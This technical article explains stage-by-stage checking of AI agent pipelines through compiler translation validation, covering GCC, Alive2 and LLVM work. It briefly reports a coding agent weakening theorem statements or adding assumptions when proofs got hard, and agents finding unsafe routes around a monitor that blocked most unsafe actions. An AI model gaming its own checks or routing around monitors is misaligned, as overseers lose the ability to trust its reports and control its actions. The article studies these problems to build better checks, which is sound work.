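# Checking every intermediate result of a multi-step AI agent against its specification

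## What it means to check each stage of a pipeline

An AI agent is a language model whose output triggers actions, such as running a program or editing a file, and whose next input includes the results. Many agents work as pipelines in which the model turns a request into a requirement, the requirement into a plan, and the plan into code. An early mistake carries into every later stage, so the final product can look orderly but solve the wrong problem. Stage-by-stage checking compares each intermediate result with a statement of what it must satisfy before the next stage uses it. Compiler researchers have applied the same idea since the 1990s, building tools that check the output of each pass a compiler makes as it translates source code into machine code.

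Suppose an agent repairs a web shop's software, and a user reports that the monthly export lists some orders twice. The agent restates this as a requirement that the export for a date range contain exactly one row for each order in that range. It then writes a plan to remove duplicates in the function that merges refunds into orders, and to sort the rows by date. It writes a patch and finishes with a test report listing which tests ran and which passed.

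The *scaffold* is the ordinary program around the model that calls it, runs its tools and passes results from one step to the next. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, instead call this program the harness and use "scaffolding" for the prompts and workspace an agent starts with. Each step is a *stage*, which takes one *artifact* as input and produces another, so the example has four stages and five artifacts, counting the bug report. A *specification* states what an artifact must satisfy, in formal notation or in prose. A *checker* is whatever decides whether the artifact satisfies its specification. A *gate* is a checker written as ordinary deterministic program logic, and a *judge* is a language model asked for a verdict.

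The restated requirement is both the artifact of one stage and the specification for the patch. The patch has *conformance* if it satisfies a formal version of the requirement. *Fidelity* is whether that formal version means what the user meant. The user may have wanted refunds on separate rows and been complaining about something else, and comparing the patch with the requirement would not reveal this.

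### The producer, the final result, or every artifact

One could prove the producer correct once, for every input. Leroy (2009) did this for much of CompCert, a C compiler, in *A formally verified compiler back-end*. His theorem has the form that, for every source program S and compiled program C, if the compiler returns C for S, then C preserves the meaning of S. Nobody then has to check individual compilations for faults that the theorem rules out. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model, and even stating the theorem would take a formal account of which restatements of a bug report are correct.

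Checking only the final result takes much less work. The scaffold runs the shop's tests on the patch, and a failing test exposes a fault whichever stage introduced it. But a pass reveals little about how the agent produced the patch. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs in which a bug-fixing agent's patch passed its tests, and classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent retried blindly, repeatedly broke the code or did not verify its work along the way. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. The label is based on a score for how the agent worked, so a lucky pass may still be a correct patch.

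When the final check fails, it is hard to work backwards through a transcript to find the stage responsible. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps inherit an early mistake and can look worse than its source. A method that scores each step separately therefore tends to pick a later step instead of the source. In the experiments of *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a plain model judge identified the failing step in 2 to 4% of cases, and a more structured analysis did so in 28 to 31%. The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 50.0%. The data differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, but none of the methods is close to reliable.

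When every artifact is checked on every run, the first rejection identifies the stage that failed, provided the earlier checkers missed nothing, and the scaffold can stop before later stages run on a bad plan. The artifacts can come from any producer, including a language model that changes every month. Compiler researchers call this approach translation validation. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed it partly because any revision to a compiler that has been proved correct means redoing the proof.

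*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) compares the effort of proving a compiler optimization correct with the effort of checking its result on each run. A coding agent wrote three optimizations twice in Lean, a proof assistant whose small trusted kernel checks every step of a proof. One version came with a proof that the optimization is always right. The other had no such proof and instead produced a certificate on each run for a proved checker to examine. For removing unreachable code, the proved version took the agent almost six hours and the certificate version took 18 minutes. Across the three tasks, the proved version took 7.6 to 19.9 times as long, or 3.5 to 4.3 times as long once Rinard counted work on the shared checker.

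Certificates have to be checked at every compilation, and checking one took longer than performing the optimization and generating the certificate. The proved optimizations need no such check, but they ran more slowly because the agent had picked algorithms that were easy to prove. These results come from three simple optimizations for a small language, under one supervisor, so they give only a rough idea of how the times would compare elsewhere.

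### Refinement, and why it composes

Per-stage checks are more useful if together they establish something about the whole pipeline. The *refinement* relation makes this possible. B refines A if B does only what A allows, though B may settle choices that A leaves open. In Leroy's notation, a compiled program C refines a source program S when every observable behaviour of C is also a possible behaviour of S.

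Let A be the instruction "print a prime number", B "print a prime below 10", and C a program that prints 7. The permitted outputs are then:

- A: {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, …}
- B: {2, 3, 5, 7}
- C: {7}

If B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A, because C's set lies inside B's, which lies inside A's. There is therefore no need to compare C with A directly. The same argument works for any number of stages.

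The example also shows a drawback of checking each stage. A program that prints 11 satisfies A but fails B, so a stage-by-stage check rejects a result that the original instruction would have allowed. Every later stage is bound by the choices made in earlier ones. In the export pipeline, the requirement leaves the order of rows open, but the plan specifies sorting by date. A patch that sorts by customer name then fails the check against the plan, even if the user would have been happy with it.

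Leroy proved the corresponding theorem for compilers, that a compiler which runs two verified passes in sequence is itself verified. The theorem requires a transitive relation and a formal semantics for every intermediate language, meaning an exact account of what each program in that language does. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), about moving CompCert to Lean, describes the same structure, with one proof per pass and a single final theorem about the generated assembly code.

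An agent's artifacts seldom have such a semantics. Suppose a date range is in the shop's local time in the requirement but is treated as UTC in the plan. Each check can pass under its own interpretation while the export omits orders from the last evening of the month. A schema, which declares the data's format, does not prevent this. In a physics example from Menzo and colleagues, a schema can establish that a value is a number, whereas a "contract" would add that the number is a mass in a certain unit and frame of reference. They propose that software compare the properties each operation requires with those the previous one guarantees, and report every handoff as compatible, convertible, incompatible or unresolved. Their field does not yet have a shared framework for doing this.

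Even with a shared meaning, composition fails if one stage assumes more than the previous stage guarantees. Suppose the patch removes duplicates by comparing neighbouring rows, which works if the merged table is already sorted by order number. A checker that assumes sorted input will accept the patch. If the plan doesn't guarantee sorted input, both stages pass and the export still lists orders twice.

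*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes repeated gaps like this in Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote together with its proofs. The agent would get stuck on properties of the intermediate code that the code generator's proof relied on, and some of those properties were false. The fix was often to add checks earlier in the pipeline so that the earlier stages guaranteed these properties.

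Rules about single actions do not compose in this way, because they don't relate an output to an input. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study, and the review rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings, including this one, as low or very low.

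### What a checker gets wrong, and what it rests on

A checker can reject a correct artifact, which is a *false alarm*, or accept a wrong one, which is a *missed fault*. No checker can decide in every case whether two programs mean the same thing. Leroy therefore requires a validator to reject whenever it cannot establish that they do, which means fewer missed faults but more false alarms. Taken to the extreme, this is useless, because even a compiler that reports an error on every input meets his definition of a verified compiler. A rejection is easier to act on if it comes with a *witness*, a concrete input or behaviour that shows why the artifact failed, such as an order table that still yields duplicates.

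The two errors have different effects on a pipeline that retries. Suppose each new patch is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the scaffold asks for patches until one passes. The checker accepts a wrong patch with probability α and rejects a correct one with probability β. The patch that passes is then correct with probability

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

With p = 0.5, α = 0.2 and no false alarms, this comes to 0.83, and more retries do not raise it. With α = 0 it is 1 for any β below 1, so false alarms only add time. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, proved this asymmetry for systems that sample many answers and keep one the checker rates highly. The asymmetry is exact only when one of the two error rates is zero. If the checker with α = 0.2 also rejects half of the correct patches, the figure drops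 from 0.83 to 0.71.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a passed check to show that a result meets its specification. For the export, this includes the test runner, the code that copies results into the test report, and the tests themselves. Pnueli and colleagues kept theirs small by splitting the validator in two. A complicated analyzer searches for a proof, which must then pass a very simple proof checker that is almost "verifiable by inspection". A bug in the analyzer therefore cannot make the validator accept a bad translation.

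Proofs also leave some parts of a system to be trusted without proof. Axon's proofs cover the steps from the parsed program to assembly code, but not the parser that reads the source text or the printer that writes the result. An ordinary test also found that Axon used a processor register that macOS reserves. A proof could easily have missed this fault because the mathematical model of the machine described only the hardware. When a proof became difficult, Rinard's agent sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion or added assumptions. A proof assistant will accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem, so somebody still has to read what the theorem states.

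### Kinds of evidence

A pass can mean very different things depending on the checker behind it.

| Evidence | What a pass means for the export patch | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | The patch is well formed and applies to the code | Anything about what the code does |
| Test | No duplicates in three sample months | Any input without a test |
| Model judgement | A judge read the requirement and the patch and found no conflict | Whatever the judge overlooked |
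| Bounded proof | No duplicates for any table of up to eight rows | Faults that need a larger table |
| Full proof | No duplicates for a table of any size | The theorem's wording and the rest of the trusted base |

Bounded proofs often come from an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. Whether tests or model judgements are stronger evidence is debatable. A model judge can consider parts of the requirement that no test covers, but its approval is never certain, while a test gives a definite result for the inputs it runs. Strong evidence can also support a weak claim. For example, a full proof that the patch never crashes doesn't show that it handles the duplicates correctly. For a requirement or a plan in ordinary prose, only the format check and the model judge are available until someone writes a formal version.

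Process reward models also assess intermediate steps, but they give each step a learned score instead of checking it against a stated specification. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, contrast them with outcome reward models, which judge only final answers. The score may rate whether a step is correct or estimate the chance that the partial solution will end in a right answer, a distinction made in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). In 2026 developers use these models for verification, search, self-correction and training. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, find the lowest-scoring step, keep what came before it and have the model regenerate the rest. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, score the actions of a bug-fixing agent, both as a training reward and to discard weak candidate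 actions at run time. Step scores can help in training because a single reward per run credits every step alike. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, asked a general-purpose model whether each step had made progress, added its answers to the training signal, and raised a small agent's success on simulated household tasks from 66.3% to 90.0%. A score that is useful in training can still be a poor basis for accepting or rejecting steps. One model in the comparison by Agrawal and colleagues recognized 95% of correct reasoning steps but accepted 69% of the incorrect ones, and their own training method reduced the latter figure only to 47%.

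## GCC: comparing the program before and after every optimization pass

Translation validation started with a small, predictable translator and reached a full optimizing compiler two years later. Pnueli and colleagues considered proving a compiler correct extremely complex, and expected the need to redo the proof after each revision to "freeze" the compiler's design. They listed five things that a validator needs instead:

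- a mathematical model that can represent both the source program and the generated one
- a definition of "correct implementation" as a refinement relation between two such models
- a method for proving that one model refines another
- an analyzer that applies the method automatically and produces either a proof or a counterexample
- a simple proof checker that makes the final decision

Their translator turned SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to inputs, into C. One example program reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number. The generated C code is an endless loop, and at one point in the loop body its variables always match those of the SIGNAL program, so the validator can compare the two programs once per iteration. Pnueli and colleagues saw "no chance" of an algorithm that finds such a correspondence for any two programs. Their own algorithm worked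 because the code generator always produced the same loop structure. In a follow-up, they noted that validation becomes harder as a translator's optimizations grow more varied and sophisticated.

### How the GCC validator works

In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) applied the idea to GCC, the GNU project's C compiler, without modifying it. GCC's optimizer runs up to 13 passes, all on one intermediate language called RTL. A command-line option makes GCC write out the program after each pass, and Necula's script compared each version with the next.

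He counted two versions of a function as equivalent if they make the same function calls in the same order and return the same value. The arguments and the contents of memory must also agree at each call and return. Between calls, a pass may rearrange the code freely. The validator checks this in four steps:

1. **Symbolic evaluation.** The validator splits each version into basic blocks, which are stretches of code with no branch in the middle. It works out what each block does as a formula over the block's starting values. Two blocks that use different temporary variables and a different order of instructions can both reduce to "return (5 + i) + (i · 5)".
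2. **Matching.** It walks through both versions in parallel. At each branch in the old version, it infers whether the pass kept the branch, reversed it, or removed it and kept one side.
3. **Constraints.** For each matched pair of points, it writes down equations that must hold, for example that two branch conditions agree or that two returned values are equal.
4. **Solving.** It simplifies the equations with algebra and substitution, and carries them back to the blocks that lead to each point. If no equation is left over, the validator accepts the pass.

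The outcome is a *simulation relation*, a list of corresponding points in the two programs with the equations that relate the programs' variables at those points. Checking a given relation is fairly easy, and most of the difficulty is in finding one.

### A loop checked by hand

The following example simplifies one of Necula's. The pass replaces a multiplication inside a loop with a faster addition. The variables `g` and `n` are local and do not change.

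Before the pass:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    a[i] = g*i + 3
    i = i + 1
return i
```

After the pass:

```
k = 0
r = 3
while k < n:
    a[k] = r
    k = k + 1
    r = r + g
return k
```

The validator matches the two loop tests, the two loop bodies and the two returns. The tests must agree, so (i < n) = (k < n). Both versions must write to the same address, so a + i = a + k, and write the same value, so r = g·i + 3. The return values must agree, so i = k.

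The equation i = k takes care of the tests and the addresses. What remains is to show that i = k and r = g·i + 3 hold every time the programs reach the loop test. They can reach it in two ways:

- From the start, i = 0, k = 0 and r = 3. The equations become 0 = 0 and 3 = g·0 + 3, which are both true.
- From the previous iteration, i, k and r have become i + 1, k + 1 and r + g. The first equation still holds. The second becomes r + g = g·(i + 1) + 3, and replacing r with g·i + 3 makes both sides g·i + g + 3.

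No equations are left over, so the validator accepts the pass. This is a proof by induction and covers every value of n. If the pass had wrongly started r at 0, the equation 0 = 3 would have remained, and the validator would have reported the mismatch but not a concrete failing input.

In the original example, `g` is a global variable in memory, so the validator must also show that writing to the array never overwrites `g`. It uses GCC's rule that two distinct global variables do not overlap. Necula points out that this could be false, because nothing checks the index against the array's bounds. A checker that shares an assumption with the producer will miss any fault that follows from that assumption.

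### Coverage, cost and false alarms

Necula ran the validator on the compilation of GCC 2.91 itself, with 5,909 functions, and of the Linux 2.2 kernel, with 2,627. He turned on every available optimization at its most aggressive level. His results for GCC, on a 400 MHz Pentium Pro, were:

| Pass | Failures in matching branches | Unsolved constraints | Minutes to validate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch optimization | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8.4 |
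| Common subexpression elimination (reusing a value already computed) | 1.5% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| Loop optimization | 3.0% | 3.2% | 17.3 |
| Register allocation | 0% | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| Instruction scheduling | 0% | 0.01% | 8.8 |

On average, validating a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself. Writing out and reading the intermediate files doubled the time. The validator had 10,500 lines of code, about as many as a single GCC pass.

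The percentages in the table make false alarms look rarer than they are for the person investigating them. For some optimizations, Necula reports a false alarm in about 10% of compiled functions. For GCC, that would mean inspecting about 590 functions after one pass. A typical pass produced 1.6 million constraints, or about 270 per function. If 3.5% of them had failed at random, almost every function would have raised an alarm, so the failures must be concentrated in a smaller share of functions. This fits his explanation that one wrongly matched branch produces several invalid constraints.

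There is much less evidence about missed faults. Necula ran an older GCC on a couple of programs known to trigger bugs in register allocation and loop unrolling, and the validator flagged both bugs. Along with the unrolling bug, it raised three false alarms in a program of only 100 lines. He reports no new bugs, and he did not plant faults to see how many the validator would miss. The validator did not check the parser, the code generator or exception handling.

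### Where the matching breaks

The matching step assumes that every branch in the new version comes from a branch in the old one. Loop unrolling, which copies a loop's body so that the program tests the loop condition less often, can add new branches, so the validator could not handle one of GCC's four kinds.

A pass can also remove a branch while keeping both outcomes possible, for example by turning "if x is positive, add it to the sum" into a single conditional-move instruction that selects one of two values. Dahiya and Bansal, in *Black-box equivalence checking across compiler optimizations*, report that Necula's validator fails on this change. Tristan, Govereau and Morrisett (2011), in *Evaluating Value-Graph Translation Validation for LLVM*, expected loop unswitching to cause trouble too, because it moves a test out of a loop and copies the loop for each outcome.

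The validator is also limited to relating variables through equations. Compilers sometimes replace the loop test i < n with i ≠ n. This is safe only if i never exceeds n, which the validator cannot express because it is an inequality.

Some optimizations leave no useful correspondence between the intermediate states of the old and new programs. Loop interchange swaps an inner and an outer loop, so the old program might fill a table row by row and the new one column by column. Halfway through, the two tables have different cells filled in. Goldberg's *Translation Validation of Loop Optimizations and Software Pipelining in the TVOC Framework* describes the rule that Pnueli's group later used for such cases. The validator must show that any two iterations whose order the pass has swapped have the same effect in either order. If they do, the reordered loop is correct.

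### Guessing, hints and proofs

Necula's matching step gives each possible match a score from 0 to 1. It compares the function calls in the two versions, the serial numbers GCC gives to instructions, and source line numbers. He thought these heuristics were the part most likely to break when GCC changed, and suggested that compilers label each branch with its origin.

A wrong guess generally leaves constraints that the validator cannot solve, so it causes a false alarm. A wrong hint from the compiler does the same, as long as the checker verifies the hint before relying on it. So even an unreliable producer, such as a language model, can safely supply hints.

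Validators have relied on compilers for different amounts of information about their optimizations. According to Goldberg, Intel's Open Research Compiler wrote a file describing its loop optimizations, and the validator confirmed that the new code had resulted from them. When there was no description, the validator used heuristics. In *Validation of GCC optimizers through trace generation*, Kanade modified GCC 4.1.0 to record each optimization as a series of basic transformations. The validator checks that this record matches what the optimizer did and that every transformation in it was sound. For every 1,000 lines of GCC, the method needs an estimated 21 lines of extra compiler code and 140 lines of formal specification. According to Tristan and colleagues, Kanade's approach produced no false alarms on three optimizations but did not scale beyond functions of a few hundred instructions.

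Namjoshi and Zuck (2013), in *Witnessing Program Transformations*, proposed that each pass output the whole simulation relation, using information from its analysis of whether the optimization was allowed. The relations for successive passes combine into one for the entire sequence. For each pass, someone who understands it has to write the code that generates the relation, and generating and checking the relation adds time to every compilation.

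*Credible Compilation* (Rinard, 1999) proposed that the compiler supply a complete proof. Suppose a pass replaces i + x + y with i + 3. The proof first establishes that x = 1 and y = 2 whenever the program reaches that line, and then that the old and new programs compute the same result. If the proof fails, the compiler discards the pass's output and continues with the previous version. Rinard concluded that a compiler could safely include unreliable passes. A pass could even attempt an optimization without analyzing whether it is legal and let the proof checker filter out the failures. A scaffold that asks a language model for patches until one passes the tests works similarly, but tests are a far weaker check than a proof.

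Hints require someone to maintain the code that produces them. Tristan and colleagues rejected them for LLVM, another widely used compiler, because its developers update the optimizations at a "frantic pace". Their validator needs no help from the optimizer, but its rules copy the rewrites LLVM usually makes, such as replacing a + a with a bit shift, so it still needs updating when those rewrites change. A language model can now do some of this work. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), Liao, Xu and colleagues had a model propose proofs and counterexamples for Lean to check, and settled 147 of 148 LLVM transformations.

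### One pass at a time, or source against final code

A single pass usually makes a limited kind of change, so much of the program stays the same and the validator needs only a few kinds of reasoning. After a dozen passes, a loop may have a different test, variables in different places and fewer branches, and the validator has to account for all these changes at once. Dahiya and Bansal note that in such cases Necula's method of carrying equations backwards produces formulas too large for solvers to handle in time.

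They built a checker for this harder problem and used it to compare unoptimized with optimized machine code from four compilers. It proved 76% of function pairs equivalent at the standard optimization level, O2, and 72% at the more aggressive O3. Most failures were timeouts, even with a limit of five hours per pair. Tristan and colleagues checked a sequence of seven LLVM optimizations together and validated 80% of functions. These rates come from different compilers and programs, so they do not measure the advantage of checking each pass separately.

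Checking every pass has drawbacks. False alarms add up across passes, so if each of 13 passes raised one on a random 1% of functions, about 12% of functions would have at least one. The validator also needs an exact definition of the intermediate language, and it rejects a bad step even when later passes make that step harmless.

*smtgcc*, a more recent validator for GCC, uses an SMT solver to check whether the program after each pass refines the program before it. For a function that sums the first n elements of an array, it identified the passes between which the error appeared and gave n = 5 as an input that triggers it. Its documentation lists function calls and exceptions as unsupported. Its developer, Krister Walfridsson, runs it every week on GCC's test suite and finds a newly introduced bug about once a month.

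He also lists ten open bugs, including the one in the array example, in which a pass adds undefined behaviour, meaning that the language no longer specifies what the program does. With GCC's current order of passes, none of them leads to wrong machine code in practice, so a check of the source against the final code could accept these compilations. GCC's developers still have a reason to fix the bugs, because changing the order could expose them. In other cases, the fault is in the definition of GCC's intermediate language, GIMPLE. In *Formalizing the semantics of GIMPLE*, Walfridsson found that the passes sometimes need to express things that GIMPLE does not allow.

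## LLVM: an automatic checker and an incomplete language definition

Work on LLVM, which developers use to compile C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages, had as a central finding that the definition of its intermediate language has gaps. A front end translates each source language into LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), a series of passes optimizes the IR, and a back end turns it into machine code. A reference manual describes the IR in English. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presented a tool that checks whether a function's IR after a pass refines its IR before the pass. The tool translates both versions into logical formulas and uses an SMT solver to compare them, whereas Necula's validator matched branches.

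### Undefined behaviour and poison values

When an LLVM program has *undefined behaviour*, for example because it divides by zero, the compiled program may do anything. This gives the optimizer some freedom but also restricts it, because a pass must not move a division to where it could divide by zero when the original program would not.

For less drastic errors, LLVM has *poison values*. An addition that overflows can yield poison, which marks the result as meaningless without stopping the program. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison. Only certain uses, such as branching on the value, cause undefined behaviour. A pass can move an addition out of a loop even if the addition might overflow, because an unused poison value does no harm.

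The following optimization is legal only because of poison. Numbers here have 8 bits and run from −128 to 127. The label `nsw` ("no signed wrap") means the addition yields poison if it overflows. C leaves signed overflow undefined, so a C compiler can add this label.

Before the pass:

```
t = x + 1   (nsw)
return t > x
```

After the pass:

```
return true
```

For every x up to 126, both versions return true. For x = 127, the addition overflows, so t and the comparison are both poison, meaning their results are meaningless. The optimizer may replace poison with any value, including true, so the new version refines the old one. Without the label, 127 + 1 would wrap around to −128, the original function would return false, and the optimization would be wrong.

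Refinement works in one direction only. Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1* compares a function that divides x by y with one that does the same but returns 8888 when y is 0. Replacing the first with the second is legal, because the first function's behavior is undefined when y is 0. The reverse replacement is illegal, and Alive2 reports y = 0 as the counterexample.

### How Alive2 uses the solver

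Alive2 describes each variable with one formula for its value and another for whether it is poison. It also builds formulas for the contents of memory and for whether the function has triggered undefined behaviour. Where branches meet, it joins their formulas with an if-then-else. For the example above, with p standing for "x was already poison", the results are:

| Version | Value returned | Poison when |
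|---|---|---|
| Before the pass | x + 1 > x | p is true, or x = 127 |
| After the pass | true | never |

The solver then searches for an input on which refinement fails. Here that means an input for which the old result is well defined and differs from the new one:

p is false, x ≠ 127, and x + 1 ≤ x.

No 8-bit number satisfies these conditions. By establishing this, the solver in effect proves the optimization correct for all inputs. Without the `nsw` label, the condition x ≠ 127 disappears and the solver returns x = 127.

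When a function has several permitted results for one input, every result the new version can produce must refine a result the old version could have produced. Alive2 splits the comparison into several queries, such as whether the new version triggers undefined behaviour where the old one did not, and whether the two leave different contents in memory. This makes each query easier to solve and the error message more specific.

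Alive2 found a bug in an LLVM pass that replaced the sum a + b + c + d, in which every addition carried the `nsw` label, with faster code that first computes a + c and b + d. The new additions kept the label. For the 8-bit values a = 100, b = −100, c = 100 and d = −100, the original code computes 0, then 100, then 0. The new code starts with 100 + 100, which overflows and yields poison. The fix dropped the label from the new additions.

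LLVM also has a checker that needs much less computation, a structural verifier that developers can run after every pass. It checks that the IR is well formed, for example that every block ends in a branch or a return and that every variable is defined before it is used. It does not compare the program with the previous version. If a pass replaced the comparison above with `return false`, the verifier would accept the wrong result because it would still be well formed.

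### Missed faults instead of false alarms

Unlike Leroy's validators, which reject whenever they are in doubt, Alive2 raises an alarm only when it has found a concrete failure. Lopes and colleagues aimed for no false alarms at all, and accepted missed faults in return. These come from three limits:

- **Loops.** Alive2 copies each loop's body a fixed number of times and ignores executions that would need more iterations. Two copies are usually enough for passes that do not restructure loops. A pass that merges 32 iterations into one needs at least 64, so that the check covers two iterations of the new loop.
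- **Time and memory.** Alive2 stops the solver after a set time or once it uses too much memory, and reports no verdict.
- **Unsupported features.** Alive2 modelled only 54 of LLVM's 258 general-purpose built-in operations. It treats any other as a call to an unknown function that could return anything. If a counterexample depends on what that function returns, Alive2 lists the unsupported feature instead of raising an alarm.

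Lopes and colleagues estimated how much Alive2 misses by running it on 36 known LLVM bugs, picked at random from other people's reports. It found 29. Of the seven it missed, one involved an infinite loop and another appeared only after about 65,000 iterations. It missed the other five because it assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even if the function has their addresses. All 36 bugs concerned optimizations within a single function. Alive2 does not check passes that work across functions, so it must miss a larger share of faults overall.

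Alive2's trusted base includes its own 23,000 lines of code, LLVM's parser and the Z3 solver. While developing Alive2, the team found six bugs that could make Z3 give a wrong answer.

### Results on tests and on real programs

Lopes and colleagues first ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's test suite, which took 2.5 hours on an eight-core machine. It flagged 121 failures, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail when an outside tool interferes. The team reported 47 bugs that LLVM's developers didn't already know about, and 28 of them had been fixed by publication.

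LLVM had been passing these tests. The tests' built-in checks look for expected text in the output, so a test of whether LLVM turns a division into a shift might only look for a shift instruction. Alive2 used the same test programs but compared their meaning before and after optimization. A test suite can therefore contain the inputs that expose a bug and still pass if its checks on the output are too weak.

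Alive2 settled far fewer cases on five real programs, with each solver call limited to one minute. The table counts pairs of function versions from before and after a pass, or group of passes, that changed the code. The percentages are shares of those pairs.

| Program | Changed pairs | Proved correct | Alarms | Timed out | Unsupported feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 2,200 | 15% | 10 | 25% | 51% |
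| gzip | 2,600 | 34% | 4 | 35% | 29% |
| oggenc | 1,800 | 24% | 4 | 33% | 37% |
| ph7 | 5,600 | 25% | 28 | 24% | 49% |
| SQLite | 12,200 | 19% | 38 | 17% | 62% |

Nearly half of the pairs with only supported features timed out. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

These rates are tolerable for finding bugs, because each alarm is useful regardless of the results for the other pairs. They would be a serious problem for a gate that decides whether a pipeline may continue. Across the five programs, Alive2 proved only 22% of the changes correct. A scaffold that passed every change that didn't raise an alarm would let through more than three quarters of the changes without a proof, while one that required a proof would stop at almost every sizeable function.

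### A manual that different passes read differently

Many of the bugs were disagreements about what the IR means. The `select` instruction, for example, takes a condition and two values and returns one of the values. The manual was vague about what happens if the value not chosen is poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible answers and found that different parts of LLVM relied on several of them. These conflicts had already led to wrong machine code.

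LLVM would replace "if x then y, else false", written as a `select`, with the logical operation "x and y". Suppose x is false and y is poison. If `select` ignores the value it does not choose, the original returns false but the replacement returns poison, so the replacement is wrong. The manual could have made it legal by declaring that poison in either value makes the result poison. But LLVM also turns simple if-statements into `select` instructions, and that optimization would then have become wrong, because an if-statement never evaluates the branch it does not take.

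In *Alive2 Part 2*, Lopes and Regehr describe a repair that uses the `freeze` instruction, which turns poison into an arbitrary but ordinary value. "x and freeze(y)" is a correct replacement for the `select`. However, extra `freeze` instructions can block other optimizations and have made some compiled programs slower. Fixing a definition could therefore mean changing several passes and then recovering the lost speed.

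The work led to eight patches to LLVM's reference manual. The team wrote five of them and contributed advice or ideas to the other three, which LLVM developers wrote. The manual had not made clear, for example, whether one form of address calculation treats its index as a signed or an unsigned number.

Sometimes Alive2's definition was the one that had to change. The team had reported several optimizations as bugs based on an assumption about how poison passes through an instruction that rearranges vectors. After a discussion, LLVM's developers settled on a different meaning. A solver's answer depends on the definitions it is given, so even a tool designed to avoid false alarms will raise them when its developers have guessed a definition wrong. Lopes and colleagues wanted LLVM to follow a consistent set of definitions, even if it differed from theirs.

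Developers can also change a language to make it easier to reason about. LLVM has another special value, `undef`, which can stand for a different number each time a program uses it. If x is `undef`, then x + x can be odd, although shifting x left by one bit always gives an even number. Lopes and Regehr counted 95 failures in LLVM's tests at one point, and 25 of them would have been correct optimizations if `undef` did not exist. Liao and colleagues note that LLVM has since deprecated `undef`.

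### Memory, where no single definition was enough

In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues extended Alive2 to optimizations that involve memory. They found 21 new bugs, 10 of which had fixes by publication. In one case, LLVM replaced code that copied 64 bits with code that copied only 32.

They also had to define what `malloc` does. This is the C function that reserves memory, and it returns a null pointer if it fails. Some programs check for null, while others assume that there is always enough memory. The optimizer should work for both kinds of program, and it should be able to delete a reservation that nothing uses. Lee and colleagues tried three definitions:

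- **`malloc` always succeeds.** The optimizer may delete unused reservations, but it may also delete every check for null, which would break careful programs.
- **`malloc` succeeds exactly when enough memory is free.** The checks for null are safe. But deleting an unused reservation changes how much memory is free for later ones, so this useful optimization becomes illegal.
- **`malloc` may return null at any time.** The optimizer may delete unused reservations and must keep the checks. But a program that never checks might now write through a null pointer, which is undefined behaviour, so the optimizer could replace the whole program with one that exits immediately.

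They solved this by requiring an optimization to pass under both the "always succeeds" and the "may return null at any time" definitions, since each forbids the harmful changes that the other allows. The same approach could work when an agent's requirement has two reasonable readings, as long as some result satisfies both.

To speed up the solver, Lee and colleagues left out some behaviours that they thought no real optimization would exploit. For example, they placed a function's own memory and all other memory in separate halves of the address space. They justified this partly by assuming that the compiler is not malicious. That assumption is less safe when a language model writes the code and retries until a version passes.

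### arm-tv: checking the back end

Alive2 compares IR with IR, so it does not cover the last step to machine code. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) presents arm-tv, which checks this step for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind most phones use. It translates the ARM instructions back into IR, simplifies the result with LLVM's own optimizer, and uses an extended version of Alive2 to check that the simplified IR refines the original. The check therefore also relies on LLVM's optimizer being correct.

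They found 46 cases in which the back end produced wrong code, and LLVM's developers have fixed 41. In one of them, a program replaced one element of a 16-byte vector in memory. The back end turned this into an instruction that writes one byte at the vector's address plus the index. With an index of 16 or more, the instruction would overwrite memory outside the vector, which an attacker might be able to exploit. In the IR, an index that is too large makes the new vector poison, but the program still writes only to those 16 bytes. The corrected code divides the index by 16 and uses the remainder. For an index of 20, it changes element 4, which is legal because the whole vector is already poison.

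Another bug came from two specifications that nobody had reconciled. LLVM's IR can require the caller to extend a one-bit argument to 32 bits by repeating its sign bit, which turns "true" into −1. ARM's rules for function calls require the caller to pad a one-bit argument with zeros to eight bits, which gives 1. LLVM has two alternative components for choosing ARM instructions, and they combined these rules differently. arm-tv's interpretation matched one component's, so it flagged the other. LLVM's developers decided that the flagged component was right, so the other component and arm-tv both had to change.

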